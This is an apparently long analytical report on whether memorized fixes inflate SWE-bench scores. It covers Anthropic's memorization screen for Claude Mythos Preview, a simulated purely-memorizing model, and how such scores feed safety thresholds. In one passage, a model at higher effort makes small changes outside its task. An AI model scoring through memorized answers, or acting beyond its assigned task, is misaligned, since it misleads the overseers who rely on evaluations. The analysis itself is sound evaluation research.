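All five models did worse on the new tasks, but by very different amounts. MiniMax M2.7 scored 7.6 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on Verified but 10.4 points lower on the new tasks. This reversal could be because MiniMax M2.7 was more familiar with Verified or had trained more on similar tasks. It could also be due to the scaffolds, which differed between the two sets of results and may have suited one model better. A general difference in difficulty can't easily explain it, because both models attempted the same tasks. With only 57 new tasks, each score on them also has a standard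 error of over 6 points from the choice of tasks.

New tasks can differ a lot in difficulty from one month to the next. Kimi K2.5 scored 37.9% on the leaderboard's January 2026 tasks and 58.5% on its February tasks. The model hadn't changed, so its memory can't explain a rise of more than 20 points. In February the leaderboard also removed an 80-step limit and began supplying the names of functions that some tests required. An evaluator who compared Verified with the January tasks would have found a much larger gap than one who used February's, and could have mistaken the extra gap for inflation.

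### When the gap disappears

Some comparisons show no advantage on older tasks. *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026) tested agents on bugs in LLVM, a widely used set of tools for turning source code into runnable programs. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did at least as well on bugs fixed after the models' release as on older ones. But the newer set contained fewer medium and hard bugs, which could have hidden an advantage on the older set.

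*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) dealt with this problem by comparing security flaws of the same type in the same projects. Models seemed to find more of the flaws fixed after the cutoff than before it, but after this adjustment the difference was inconclusive for all five models.

Even a well-matched comparison can miss contamination if the questions don't lead the model to recall what it memorized. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Test of Time*, using research papers in mathematics and physics. On multi-step problems that a language model wrote from the papers, the eight models tested did no worse on papers from after their training cutoffs, and on average did 2.2 points better. When the task was instead to fill in words blanked out of the papers' abstracts, three older models did 3.5 to 5.3 points worse on the later papers.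 The researchers also found that using a language model to transform the problems in a coding benchmark could remove a drop in scores that earlier researchers had reported.

SWE-bench is closer to the blanked-out abstracts because an agent sees the original issue and code, so memory should have a good chance of helping. In the SchrodingerRepo experiment, though, rewording the issue left two models' scores unchanged. If memory helped those models, the familiar code was probably enough to trigger recall.

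### How much inflation is plausible

For the mid-sized and older models tested so far, the evidence fits an inflation of a few points, and probably not much more than ten. In SchrodingerRepo, scores across the full set of 500 tasks fell by 6.0 to 11.2 points, and some of that drop probably reflects lost meaning or the limit on actions. Results from the two releases of DeepSeek-V3 suggest that their inflation differs by around 5 points. The gaps between Verified and newer benchmarks are larger, but they can't support a higher estimate because they mix inflation with differences in difficulty.

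The control for SchrodingerRepo was so small that it is hard to rule out, for any one model, that familiarity added no points. The evidence fits much less well with the claim that most of these models' scores come from familiar names and layouts, since the four models still solved between 75% and 92% as many tasks under the full disguise as before.

These estimates may not apply to the leading models. The models in the SchrodingerRepo study scored between 45% and 73% on the original tasks. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% on Verified and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. A stronger model could solve more of the memorized tasks without relying on memory, which would reduce the inflation, but it may also have memorized more fixes, which would increase it.

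The tasks with faulty tests could matter more for these models than for weaker ones. An agent that scores 97.0% fails 15 tasks, so it must pass at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers judged to be materially faulty. If it passed all 67 only because of memory, memory would add 13.4 points on these tasks alone. If it could have solved half of them by skill or good guesses, memory would add about 6.7.

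Comparing tasks by date is also becoming harder. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* reports that the training data of the Claude Opus and Grok models it tested runs to June 2026, which left no later fixes to compare. *PROBE* (2026), which tests whether agents find the same bugs that maintainers fixed, found no sign that agents favour bugs with earlier fixes. But it notes that such a test can reveal contamination only if a model's cutoff falls within the period the bugs cover, and three of the models it tested have no published cutoff. The experiment with disguised repositories doesn't depend on a cutoff date, so an evaluator could run it on a leading model now and add a control group of new tasks as they become available.

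## Rescoring after removing tasks a model may have memorized

A developer who has already run a model on SWE-bench can look for memorization without running it again. They compare each of the model's patches with the gold patch, flag the tasks where the two are suspiciously similar, and recalculate the score without those tasks. If a new model beats an older one only because it has memorized more fixes, its lead should shrink.

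Anthropic used this method in April 2026 to defend the scores of Claude Mythos Preview, which solved 93.9% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 80.8% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. The method requires few resources, but its reliability depends on how well the developer can recognize memorized patches.

### Anthropic's screen for Claude Mythos Preview

The main detector is an auditor, a Claude model that compares each patch with the gold patch and estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that the solution was memorized. Two programmers who correct the same one-line mistake will often write the same line, so Anthropic instructed the auditor to discount any overlap that a competent solver would produce anyway. The auditor looks for exact copies of code where other solutions were possible, and for distinctive comments that also appear in the gold patch. Comments are useful evidence because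 they don't affect the tests, so a model is unlikely to produce the same wording without having memorized it. A second detector uses a simple rule to flag patches that share a lot of comment text with the gold patch.

Anthropic ran both detectors on every attempt by every model and removed a task if either detector flagged any attempt. If Opus 4.6 seems to have memorized a task, that task is removed for Mythos Preview too, even if none of its own attempts were flagged. All the models are therefore scored on the same remaining tasks.

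Anthropic recalculated the scores at every threshold from 0 to 1 for the auditor's probabilities. A threshold of 1 keeps every task. Lower thresholds remove more tasks, until fewer than about 30 remain and the scores are mostly noise. At 0.7, which Anthropic chose as a strict reference point, the screen removes 8% to 15% of the tasks in each of Verified, Multilingual and Pro. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 narrows by at most 3.5 percentage points. The lead stays large at every threshold, and Anthropic concludes that memorization doesn't explain the improvement.

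When Anthropic put the flagged tasks back, the older models' pass rates fell but Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. The flagged tasks were therefore harder than the rest for the older models but not for Mythos Preview. Anthropic cautions that this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorized some of the harder tasks.

Mythos Preview's lead could be much larger on the removed tasks than on the rest. Suppose its lead on Verified narrowed by the full 3.5 points, from 13.1 to 9.6. If the screen removed 8% of the tasks, Mythos Preview must have led by about 53 points on those 40 tasks. If it removed 15%, the lead on those 75 tasks was about 33 points. Memorization would produce this pattern, but so might good guessing. A patch can pass an overly strict test only if it contains the same names or messages as the gold patch, and an auditor could mistake a lucky or well-informed guess for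 recall.

### A simulated model that only memorizes

*How good is Mythos?* (2026), an analysis of public data on the model, describes an objection by K. Matthew Dupree. Dupree argues that if the detector is even sometimes wrong, Anthropic's method can make a model whose gains are entirely memorized look like one that has really improved. Dupree wrote a Python program to demonstrate this, apparently the one that kmdupr33 posted as *anthropic-error*.

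The program generates 500 tasks and gives each a random memorization probability between 0.05 and 0.9. The older model solves about 80% of the tasks, chosen at random. The new model solves the same tasks, plus about half of those the older one failed. It solves these extra tasks from memory, so the program raises their memorization probabilities by a random amount between 0.1 and 0.65, capped at 0.9. The new model scores about 90%, and its 10-point lead comes entirely from memorization.

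With a threshold of 0.7, this hypothetical detector catches about two thirds of the memorized tasks, yet the lead falls only to about 9.4 points. The program doesn't follow Anthropic's rule for dropping tasks, so this result doesn't discredit Anthropic's rescoring. The program filters each model by that model's own probabilities, so the two scores cover different tasks.

Removing flagged tasks from only one model's results can skew the comparison even when the detector makes no mistakes. Suppose it flags exactly the 50 tasks the new model memorized. The program removes them from the new model's results, which leaves 400 successes out of 450, or 88.9%. The older model keeps all 500 tasks, including those 50, which it failed, and still scores 80%. The new model still leads by 8.9 points, even though it is no better than the old one. Under Anthropic's rule, both models lose the 50 tasks and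 score 400 out of 450, so the lead disappears.

Applying Anthropic's rule to the same simulated data at a threshold of 0.7 removes about 28% of the tasks and cuts the lead from 10 points to about 4.5. Readers would suspect memorization after a drop that large, so the simulation as posted is poor evidence against the screen.

Dupree's general point is still right, because the lead would remain after screening with a weaker detector. If the auditor gave memorized tasks the same range of probabilities as other tasks, the screen would remove both at the same rate and the lead would stay at about 10 points. Whether this could have happened to Anthropic depends on how many memorized tasks its detectors would have had to miss.

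### How much the detectors would have to miss

The 13.1-point lead on Verified is about 65 tasks. Suppose Mythos Preview solved all of them from memory. Let $L$ be the lead before the screen, $L'$ the lead after it, and $r$ the share of all tasks that the screen removes. On a benchmark of $N$ tasks, the lead is $LN$ tasks before the screen and $L'(1-r)N$ after it, so the share of the memorized tasks that the detectors caught is

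$$
c = 1 - \frac{L'(1-r)}{L}.
$$

The lead after the screen is at least 9.6 points. If the screen removed 8% of the tasks, the lead is at least 44 of the remaining 460 tasks, so the detectors caught at most 21 of the 65. If it removed 15%, the lead is at least 41 of the remaining 425, so they caught at most 25. Memorization could account for the whole lead only if the detectors caught no more than 33% to 38% of the memorized tasks.

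The table gives the same calculation for all three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Lead over Opus 4.6 | Smallest lead after the screen | Largest share caught, if the whole lead is memorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 13.1 points | 9.6 points | 33–38% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 9.5 points | 6.0 points | 42–46% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 24.4 points | 20.9 points | 21–27% |

These limits treat the lead as a fixed group of tasks that only Mythos Preview solves, but the scores are averages over several attempts, and Opus 4.6 probably solves a few tasks that Mythos Preview fails. If the screen removed many of those, it could have caught more of Mythos Preview's memorized tasks than the limits allow and still left the same lead. The calculation also assumes that the lead narrowed by 3.5 points on every benchmark, which is the largest narrowing Anthropic reports. Where the lead narrowed by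 less, the detectors must have caught an even smaller share for memorization to explain the lead.

Memorization seems unlikely to explain the entire lead, because the detectors would have had to miss two thirds of the memorized tasks on Verified and three quarters on Pro. But it could easily explain part of it. If the detectors catch 90% of memorized tasks and never flag a task that Mythos Preview solved without memorization, up to 27 of the 65 tasks in the lead could be memorized, which is 5.5 of the 13.1 points. If they catch only half, the limit rises to 49 tasks, or 9.9 points. False alarms would lower both figures, because the model would have solved some of the tasks the screen removed from the lead without memorization.

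The screen also tests only whether memorization explains the lead. A task that both models have memorized raises both scores and leaves the difference unchanged. Memorization could therefore add several points to the scores of both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and the lead would still remain after any filtering.

### How accurate the auditor might be

Anthropic calls its detectors imperfect but gives no error rates for them. There are reasons to expect mistakes in both directions.

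The auditor may miss the kind of memory that helps most. For example, every patch that passes django-14725 contains the parameter name `edit_only`, which GPT-5.2 had recalled, so an auditor told to ignore unavoidable overlap might well not flag it. Mythos Preview must have passed at least 51 faulty tasks, and some of them probably contribute to its lead over Opus 4.6, but we can't tell how many without results for each task.

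False alarms, on the other hand, add up quickly when one flagged attempt is enough to remove a task. If each of the three models in the comparison made five attempts per task, as Mythos Preview did, every task had 15 chances of being flagged. With a false alarm rate of only 1% per attempt, and mistakes that are independent of each other, the screen would remove

$$
1 - 0.99^{15} \approx 14\%
$$

of the tasks even if no model had memorized anything. Mistakes on the same task are probably related, which would lower the figure. Still, the fact that the screen removed 8% to 15% of a benchmark tells us very little about how much of it the models had memorized.

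*How good is Mythos?* reads the auditor's probabilities off Anthropic's chart and finds a median of 42% for tasks in Pro and 35% for tasks in Verified. The higher median for Pro is also odd, because OpenAI's direct questioning of models had found more evidence of memorization in Verified. *How good is Mythos?* concludes that either the training data contained more solutions to Pro than expected or the auditor's estimates are unreliable. Pro's tasks may also be partly responsible, because their written requirements can lead a model that hasn't memorized the solution to write code that resembles the gold patch.

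According to the same analysis, the chart shows an unfiltered Pro score of about 84.8% for Mythos Preview, although Anthropic's official figure is 77.8% and the two should match. The other benchmarks have no similarly large mismatch. Until someone explains the difference, the limits for Pro in the table above deserve less trust than those for Verified.

### Comparing patches line by line

Raghavendra and colleagues ran a simpler check on SWE Atlas, the benchmark of refactoring, test writing and questions about code. They used no AI auditor and removed no tasks. For each successful attempt at refactoring or test writing, they measured how similar the agent's patch was to the gold patch. Let $A$ be the set of lines that the agent's patch adds and $G$ the set that the gold patch adds. Their first measure, called Jaccard similarity, is

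$$
J = \frac{|A \cap G|}{|A \cup G|},
$$

the number of lines that appear in both sets divided by the number that appear in either. It is 1 when the added lines are identical and 0 when the patches have none in common. The second measure compares the two patches as continuous text.

On the refactoring tasks, the average Jaccard similarity was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. On the second measure, they averaged 0.68 and 0.61. In test writing, where there are many ways to test the same behaviour, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 had average Jaccard similarities between 0.08 and 0.11. Raghavendra and colleagues argue that a model reproducing gold patches from memory would produce a cluster of attempts with a similarity near 1, and they see no clear evidence of memorization.

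The published averages can't show whether a small cluster of patches closely matches the gold patch. An average of 0.51 would result if 30% of the patches were identical to the gold patch and the rest had an average similarity of 0.3. High similarity can also occur without memorization in refactoring, because much of the work is moving existing code, and two people who move the same function will add the same lines.

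Low similarity doesn't rule out memorization either. In the username bug from the first section, the agents' new lines differ from the gold patch only in starting with `\A` instead of `^`, yet the Jaccard similarity is 0. A model that had memorized the cause of the bug and the use of `\Z` could therefore write the line differently and appear original, while a model that had never seen the fix could keep the `^`, score 1 and appear to have memorized it. Anthropic's auditor should handle this example better, since it can take into account that the fix is short and obvious. It would still have trouble detecting a longer fix that a model had memorized in outline and written in new code.

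Comparing patches also cannot distinguish a fix the model remembered from one the agent looked up during the test, so Raghavendra and colleagues searched the agents' actions separately. They found only four attempts in which the agent had looked for content on GitHub's file server. All four attempts were by OpenAI models, and all four failed.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Anthropic could measure its detectors' accuracy directly by training a copy of a model on the gold patches for a random half of some tasks, having it attempt all of them, and counting how many of the memorized solutions the auditor flags. The auditor's flags on the other half would give its false alarm rate. If the auditor flagged, say, 70% of the memorized solutions to tasks that the older model couldn't solve, memorization could not explain the whole lead on Verified. The training data would have to include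 discussions and release notes as well as patches, because an auditor that detects copied code might still miss remembered logic.

An easier check would use the tasks whose fixes a model can recite when asked directly. *How good is Mythos?* suggests asking a model to explain the solution from the problem description, without seeing the code. If the auditor rarely flagged the tasks that Mythos Preview could explain this way, the auditor's low count of suspicious tasks would mean little. This test would also need new tasks as a control.

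Private benchmarks don't need a memorization detector. Anthropic says Mythos Preview also improved on internal benchmarks that no training data contains, but its analysis of memorization doesn't give the scores. Such gains are evidence that the model is better at programming. To show how much of the 13.1-point lead over Opus 4.6 on Verified is due to memory, Anthropic would have to publish both models' scores on private tasks that Opus 4.6 solves about as often as those in Verified. A much smaller lead on those tasks, such as 5 points, would suggest that memory contributed a lot.

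In the same system card, Anthropic checked another benchmark for memorization without using a detector. CharXiv Reasoning asks questions about charts, and Anthropic found most of its questions and answers in the training data. It rewrote 100 items so that the correct answer changed but the difficulty stayed about the same, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview scored higher on the new versions, so memorized answers can't have helped it much. Researchers could do something similar with SWE-bench by changing the behaviour an issue asks for and updating the tests so that the original fix fails. This would take more work than rewording a question about a chart, but it would reveal memorization if a model still submitted the original fix.

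### What happened to the screen afterwards

Anthropic mentions the screen in a footnote to its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7, later in April 2026. In the footnote, as quoted in the post *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, Anthropic says only that the model's lead over Opus 4.6 "holds" without the flagged tasks. Raghavendra and colleagues say Anthropic left those tasks out of the model's headline scores, but the post criticizes Anthropic for advertising the unfiltered score of 64.3% on Pro. It also objects that Anthropic didn't identify the flagged tasks, so nobody could calculate a rival's score with them removed.

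Anthropic's later system cards include less information about memorization. In May, Anthropic reported 88.6% on Verified for Claude Opus 4.8 and referred readers to the Mythos Preview card for its memorization screening. In June, it gave the same reference for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Neither card's SWE-bench section includes a new filtered score or the number of tasks the detectors flagged. The table of contents of the July card for Claude Opus 5 lists a section on SWE-bench but none on contamination.

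The reference back explains how the screen works, but the April results can't show what a later model has memorized. Which tasks are flagged depends on the patches that particular models wrote, and a model trained on newer data may have memorized different fixes. Anthropic did revise its description of SWE-bench Pro in June, from "no public ground-truth leakage" in the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 cards to "reduced" leakage in the Mythos 5 card.

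## Reading SWE-bench figures in a system card

Developers have used SWE-bench scores to show customers how a new model compares with others at release, and internally as evidence about whether a model is becoming dangerous. A score can be accurate enough for the comparison but not for the safety judgment, because a comparison only needs the difference between two models to be about right, while a safety threshold depends on the absolute score.

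### How the score entered safety decisions

When OpenAI released Verified in August 2024, it used its Preparedness Framework to rate models from Low to Critical in several risk categories, including model autonomy. OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several evaluations for the Medium level of autonomy. In the announcement, OpenAI gave no score at which a model would become Medium, and warned that SWE-bench covers only a narrow part of that level.

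In January 2025 OpenAI rated o3-mini Medium for autonomy, the first of its models to reach that level, because of its coding and research engineering. The rating had little practical effect because the framework allowed OpenAI to release models rated Medium. Three months later OpenAI dropped both the autonomy category and the Medium level, saying that the lower levels had played no part in its decisions. The closest successor is a category for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in this category if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a strong mid-career research engineer assigned to each of them would. A bug-fixing score is only indirect evidence of this ability, although in February 2026 OpenAI still called tracking progress in software engineering an important part of the framework.

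Anthropic's counterpart is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which has a threshold for models that could automate AI research. In 2025, one of the company's checks used a hard subset of Verified, taken from the 45 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers expected to take over an hour. The cutoff was solving more than half of the subset, averaged over ten runs. A model that scored below this probably couldn't do a researcher's job, but a higher score was much weaker evidence that it could, because fixing a known bug in an hour or two is much less demanding than running a research project.

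Readers can't work out the result on the hard subset from the headline score. An agent that scores 93.9% on Verified fails about 30 of the 500 tasks. It could solve anywhere from a third of the 45 hard tasks, if all its failures are among them, to all 45, if none are. An agent has to score at least 95.5%, the figure Anthropic reported for Mythos 5, before the headline score guarantees that it solves half of the hard tasks.

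A test like this can rule out a danger only while models fail it. By April 2026, Anthropic was assessing Mythos Preview on the broader question of whether AI had begun to compress two years of progress in AI research into one. The evidence included task-based evaluations, a staff survey, examples of the model falling short of human researchers, the model's position on a long-run capability trend, and outside testing. Anthropic found that the model's gains were above the earlier trend but attributed them to causes other than AI speeding up research. It concluded that the model hadn't crossed this threshold, but with less confidence than for any previous model.

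In September 2026, Anthropic considered whether Claude Opus 5.5 could substitute for its researchers and engineers, and whether AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. It answered no to both. METR (2026) investigated similar questions with ten business days of access and five tasks, one of them a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR worked under an unpaid agreement and wrote the first draft of the summary, which Anthropic could then review and edit. METR did not aim to check compliance with any particular threshold.

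These questions are much closer to the actual danger than old Django bugs, but the answers are harder for outsiders to check. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic's marginal risk decisions come down to "vibes", because the company gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement. Mowshowitz disputes its decision that Mythos 5.2, released in November, hadn't crossed the AI research threshold. By then METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The old rule was crude, but everyone knew in advance which result would cross it.

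### What an error does to a safety decision

Under the old rule, a model crossed the threshold if it solved at least 23 of the 45 hard tasks. Suppose a model can work out 19 and has memorized the fixes to four more. It crosses the threshold, and the developer may impose restrictions or delays that the model's real ability doesn't justify.

Inflation can also hide a real change. If one model crosses the threshold with the help of memory and its successor crosses it by skill, the results show no difference between them. Headline scores have the same problem near the top of the scale. A model that would solve 80% of the tasks without memory might score 90% with it. If its successor would solve 92% without memory, memory can add little, and it might score 93%. The 12-point improvement would then look like three points.

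Broken tasks usually cause the opposite error. Suppose 12 of the 45 hard tasks are impossible to solve fairly. An agent that solves 65% of the other 33 scores about 48% on the whole subset and stays below the threshold. The 12 is hypothetical, but hard tasks may well be faulty more often than other tasks, since OpenAI's 2026 audit found its 82 faulty tasks among those that o3 kept failing.

The two errors can also cancel out. A model that remembers the function names a faulty test requires gets points it would otherwise have lost. Its score may then be close to its true ability, but nobody could tell that from the score.

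Forty-five tasks is a small sample. Even with perfect tests and no memorization, a single run scoring near 50% has a standard error of about 7.5 points.

When a test is meant to rule out a danger, underestimating a model's ability is worse than overestimating it, but overestimates also cause problems. OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations risk "misrepresenting safety cases and affecting research priorities". A safety case is the argument that a system is safe enough to use.

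### One table, line by line

The main results table in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview begins with four SWE-bench benchmarks.

| Model | Verified | Pro | Multilingual | Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 77.8% | 87.3% | 59% |
| Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 53.4% | 77.8% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | — | 57.7% | — | — |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 54.2% | — | — |

According to the notes under Anthropic's table, each of Mythos Preview's scores is an average over five attempts at the whole benchmark, with default sampling settings and maximum reasoning effort. These are therefore Pass@1 scores, but a customer who runs the model at lower effort to save money may get worse results. Anthropic used its own internal scaffold for Multimodal, and names no scaffold for the other three benchmarks in either the notes or the section on SWE-bench.

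Anthropic took the GPT-5.4 and Gemini figures from their developers' reports or from public leaderboards, so each may reflect a different scaffold and different limits. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic refers readers to that model's card. That card's contents list includes Verified and Multilingual but not Pro, so readers have no obvious place to look up how the company arrived at 53.4%. The number is at least plausible, since CAIS measured 56.7% in a different scaffold.

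Mythos Preview leads Opus 4.6 by 13.1 points on Verified, which is about six times the standard error of the difference even if we treat the two scores as independent, so chance can't explain it. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro differ by a single task, which is too small a gap to be meaningful. GPT-5.4 has no entry, probably because OpenAI had already stopped publishing Verified scores.

Pro is the only one of the four with a figure for every model. GPT-5.4 scores highest, followed by Gemini and Opus 4.6, but the three scores span only 4.3 points, too narrow a gap to rank the models reliably. When CAIS ran GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 in the same scaffold, Opus 4.6 scored 6.2 points higher. The anonymous post *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* objects to the same kind of ranking for two later models, Opus 4.7 at 64.3% and GPT-5.5 at 58.6%.

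Mythos Preview's 20-point lead over GPT-5.4 on Pro is harder to dismiss. Published scores for GPT-5.4 range from 50.5% to 59.1% depending on the setup, and that 8.6-point spread is less than half of the lead. But Anthropic doesn't state in its SWE-bench section whether the agent could go online. In Cursor's test, sealing the project history and restricting internet access lowered another Claude model's score on the same benchmark by 14 points. Mythos Preview was probably the better model at these tasks, but the table is poor evidence of how much better.

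The Multilingual scores compare only Anthropic's own models. The description mentions 300 tasks, but the memorization-screen chart uses 297. Three tasks account for at most one point, much less than the 9.5-point lead, but anyone reproducing the 87.3% score would need to know which tasks Anthropic left out of the chart and whether the score includes them.

Multimodal has the largest relative gain and the least stable score. The five attempts ranged from 56.4% to 61.4%. In September Anthropic listed the newer Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 54.1%, well below Mythos Preview's 59%, although they score higher on Verified and Pro. The newer models may be worse with screenshots, or the internal scaffold may have changed, so Multimodal scores from different cards can't be read as a trend.

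The table is good evidence that, with Anthropic's settings, Mythos Preview solved many more SWE-bench tasks than Opus 4.6 did. It is weaker evidence that Mythos Preview leads the rival models, and it doesn't support a ranking of the other three models. It also doesn't show how many of its 93.9 points Mythos Preview would keep on code it had never seen.

Anthropic left one benchmark it would normally have reported, MMMU-Pro, out of the table because of contamination. MMMU-Pro asks questions about images, and Anthropic found a large fraction of those images in the training data, mostly from textbooks and homework-help sites. It couldn't write enough equally difficult replacement questions to measure the effect on the score.

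Anthropic kept a contaminated benchmark when it had some way to estimate how much contamination affected the score. For BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, it ran Mythos Preview without tools or reasoning. The model answered 24.0% of the questions correctly, or 15.1% when Anthropic looked only at short transcripts, and Anthropic considers the lower figure a better upper limit on memorization. A similar check for SWE-bench would give the model only the issue, without the repository, and count how often its patch passes. This would help readers judge the score itself, not only the model's lead over an older one.

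### Why OpenAI stopped reporting Verified and Anthropic didn't

By the time that table appeared, the two companies had taken opposite positions. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting Verified and urged other developers to do the same. It argued that gains no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real programming ability and increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. It recommended using Pro in the meantime because OpenAI's probes had found less contamination in it.

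Anthropic continued to report Verified scores because, according to the Mythos Preview card, the model kept its lead when the screen removed suspicious tasks and had also improved on private benchmarks that were not in any training data.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI was worried about how well a score reflects ability in general, while Anthropic was defending the difference between two of its models.

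OpenAI's strongest claim, that gains on Verified no longer meant much, looks overstated for Mythos Preview. The model also scored 97.6% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 42.3% for Opus 4.6, and the competition took place after its training data ended. Memorizing more of GitHub wouldn't have produced that improvement, although writing Olympiad proofs is a different task from fixing bugs. OpenAI had the better argument for safety decisions, however, because Anthropic's screen doesn't help determine whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold, which depends on the level of the score.

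OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro after about five months. The reason it gave was its audit, which found about 30% of the tasks broken. OpenAI also noted that the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Roughly a third of that rise, however, came from a change of settings.

Both companies had commercial interests in the dispute. In the April table, GPT-5.4 had the highest Pro score of any model the public could use. By June, the figures that R&D World collected had Mythos 5 at 80.3% and GPT-5.5 at 58.6%, so OpenAI was withdrawing its support from a benchmark on which it trailed badly, while Anthropic was defending benchmarks on which it led. That doesn't make OpenAI's audit wrong, and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* later repaired or removed far more tasks than OpenAI had rejected.

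Anthropic's selection of SWE-bench benchmarks has also changed from card to card. It reported Verified, Pro and Multilingual for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and all four benchmarks for Mythos Preview. In the September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it reports Pro, Multilingual and Multimodal but not Verified. Anthropic gives no reason in the SWE-bench section, but saturation seems the most likely one, since Mythos 5 had already solved all but about 22 of the Verified tasks.

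### What Anthropic reports now

SWE-bench takes up very little of the September card. The table lists the card's main programming benchmarks and the scores of Fable 5.1, the general-use version.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 81.2% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 89.1% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | not stated | 54.7% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 113 | 67.4% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | 150 | 63.6% |
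| FrontierSWE v2 | 34 | 0.57 out of 1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 55.8% |

SWE-bench Pro no longer separates Anthropic's best models very well. Fable 5 scored 80% and Opus 5 scored 79.2%, so all three are within two points. The card's table also lists 64.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Yao and colleagues got 51.4% when they ran the same model for TestJack, so a rival's score can depend heavily on who measured it.

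Anthropic does not discuss contamination in the SWE-bench section, having dropped its earlier remark about leakage in Pro and the reference to its memorization screen. It does mention contamination for DeepSWE, whose creators wrote the tasks from scratch to avoid it. It also warns that a set of mathematics problems from June 2026 may overlap with the model's training data, which runs to the same month.

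New tasks can still have the older problem of tests that reject valid solutions. When Anthropic read Fable 5.1's failures on DeepSWE, it found valid solutions that the hidden tests had rejected for being more thorough than the reference solution, for example in checking their inputs.

On FrontierCode, which also grades code quality, Fable 5.1 did best at medium effort. At higher effort it passed more of the correctness checks but made small changes outside the task, which the benchmark counts as failures. Anthropic compares Fable 5.1's medium-effort score of 63.6% with Fable 5's 64.9% at a much higher setting. This is a fair comparison of each model's best result, but it doesn't show how the models compare at the same effort.

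Anthropic documents its Terminal-Bench 4.0 results much better than its SWE-bench results. It names the scaffold, effort level and number of attempts, and compares its scores with the public leaderboard, where Opus 5 has 51.8% to Anthropic's reported 52.3%. It separately reports 60.9% for Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards. Someone assessing the model's dangers should use the Mythos 5.1 score, and an ordinary customer should use the lower Fable 5.1 score.

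The standard errors, which Anthropic gives as 1.6 to 2 points, are probably too small. Fable 5.1 made 15 attempts at each of the 66 tasks, or 990 in all. Treating those as 990 different tasks gives

$$
\sqrt{\frac{0.558 \times 0.442}{990}} \approx 0.016,
$$

which matches the lower end of Anthropic's range. The same calculation for Mythos 5.1, with 660 attempts, gives 1.9 points. With one attempt per task, the standard error for Fable 5.1 would be 6.1 points. The correct figure is somewhere between 1.6 and 6.1, so its 3.5-point lead over Opus 5 could be chance.

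Anthropic's recent launches suggest that Terminal-Bench has taken over Verified's role. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) cites it as the measure of agentic coding for that release. *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) lists it first, with Sonnet 5.5 scoring 70.6% and Sonnet 5 scoring 10.3%. Mythos 5.1 had scored 60.9% four weeks earlier, so this benchmark may not stay difficult for long either.

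Developers can also cite finished work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes software migrations that the company's engineers couldn't otherwise have completed, and a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 30 hours to produce. A model can't have memorized the result of a private migration. But the company chose the examples, and readers don't learn how often similar projects failed.

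### Questions to ask of a reported figure

- Which benchmark is it, and how many tasks did the developer run? "SWE-bench" alone could mean a set on which the same model scores 94% or 59%.
- Who measured each of the scores you are comparing? Treat a lead over a copied figure as a rough indication unless it is larger than the differences between setups.
- Does the score belong to the model you will use? Check the effort level and the safeguards, and whether another model answered some of the requests.
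- Could the agent reach the fix during the test, either online or in the project's history?
- If the developer checked for memorization, did it estimate the effect on the score or only on the lead over an older model? Did it run the check on this model or refer to an earlier one?
- Is the score above the apparent ceiling that faulty tasks set, about 84% for Verified and 75–77% for Pro?
- Which benchmarks were in the developer's last card but not in this one, and did it explain why?
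- If the score informed a safety decision, what score would have changed that decision, and did the developer name it before running the test?

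## Choosing or building a coding benchmark

If a system card doesn't answer those questions, an evaluator can run a more suitable benchmark or build a new one. Ideally, the tasks would be realistic and new to every model, and the tests would pass every correct solution and fail every incorrect one. The best models would fail many of the tasks, scores would be comparable from year to year, and outsiders could check the results. No benchmark meets all of these aims, partly because they conflict.

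Keeping a benchmark's tasks private protects them from contamination but prevents outsiders from checking them for faults. OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because its tasks are public. Regularly replacing the tasks also limits contamination, but then a higher score may only mean that the latest batch is easier, and engineers have less time to review each batch.

Realistic tasks are harder to grade because real bug reports are often vague, and automatic tests need something definite to check. Long tasks leave more room for scores to improve, but they take a lot of work to write, so a benchmark usually has few of them and chance affects the result more. A task that every model fails may also be broken, so scores may have less room to improve than they seem to.

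### Harder public tasks with private sets

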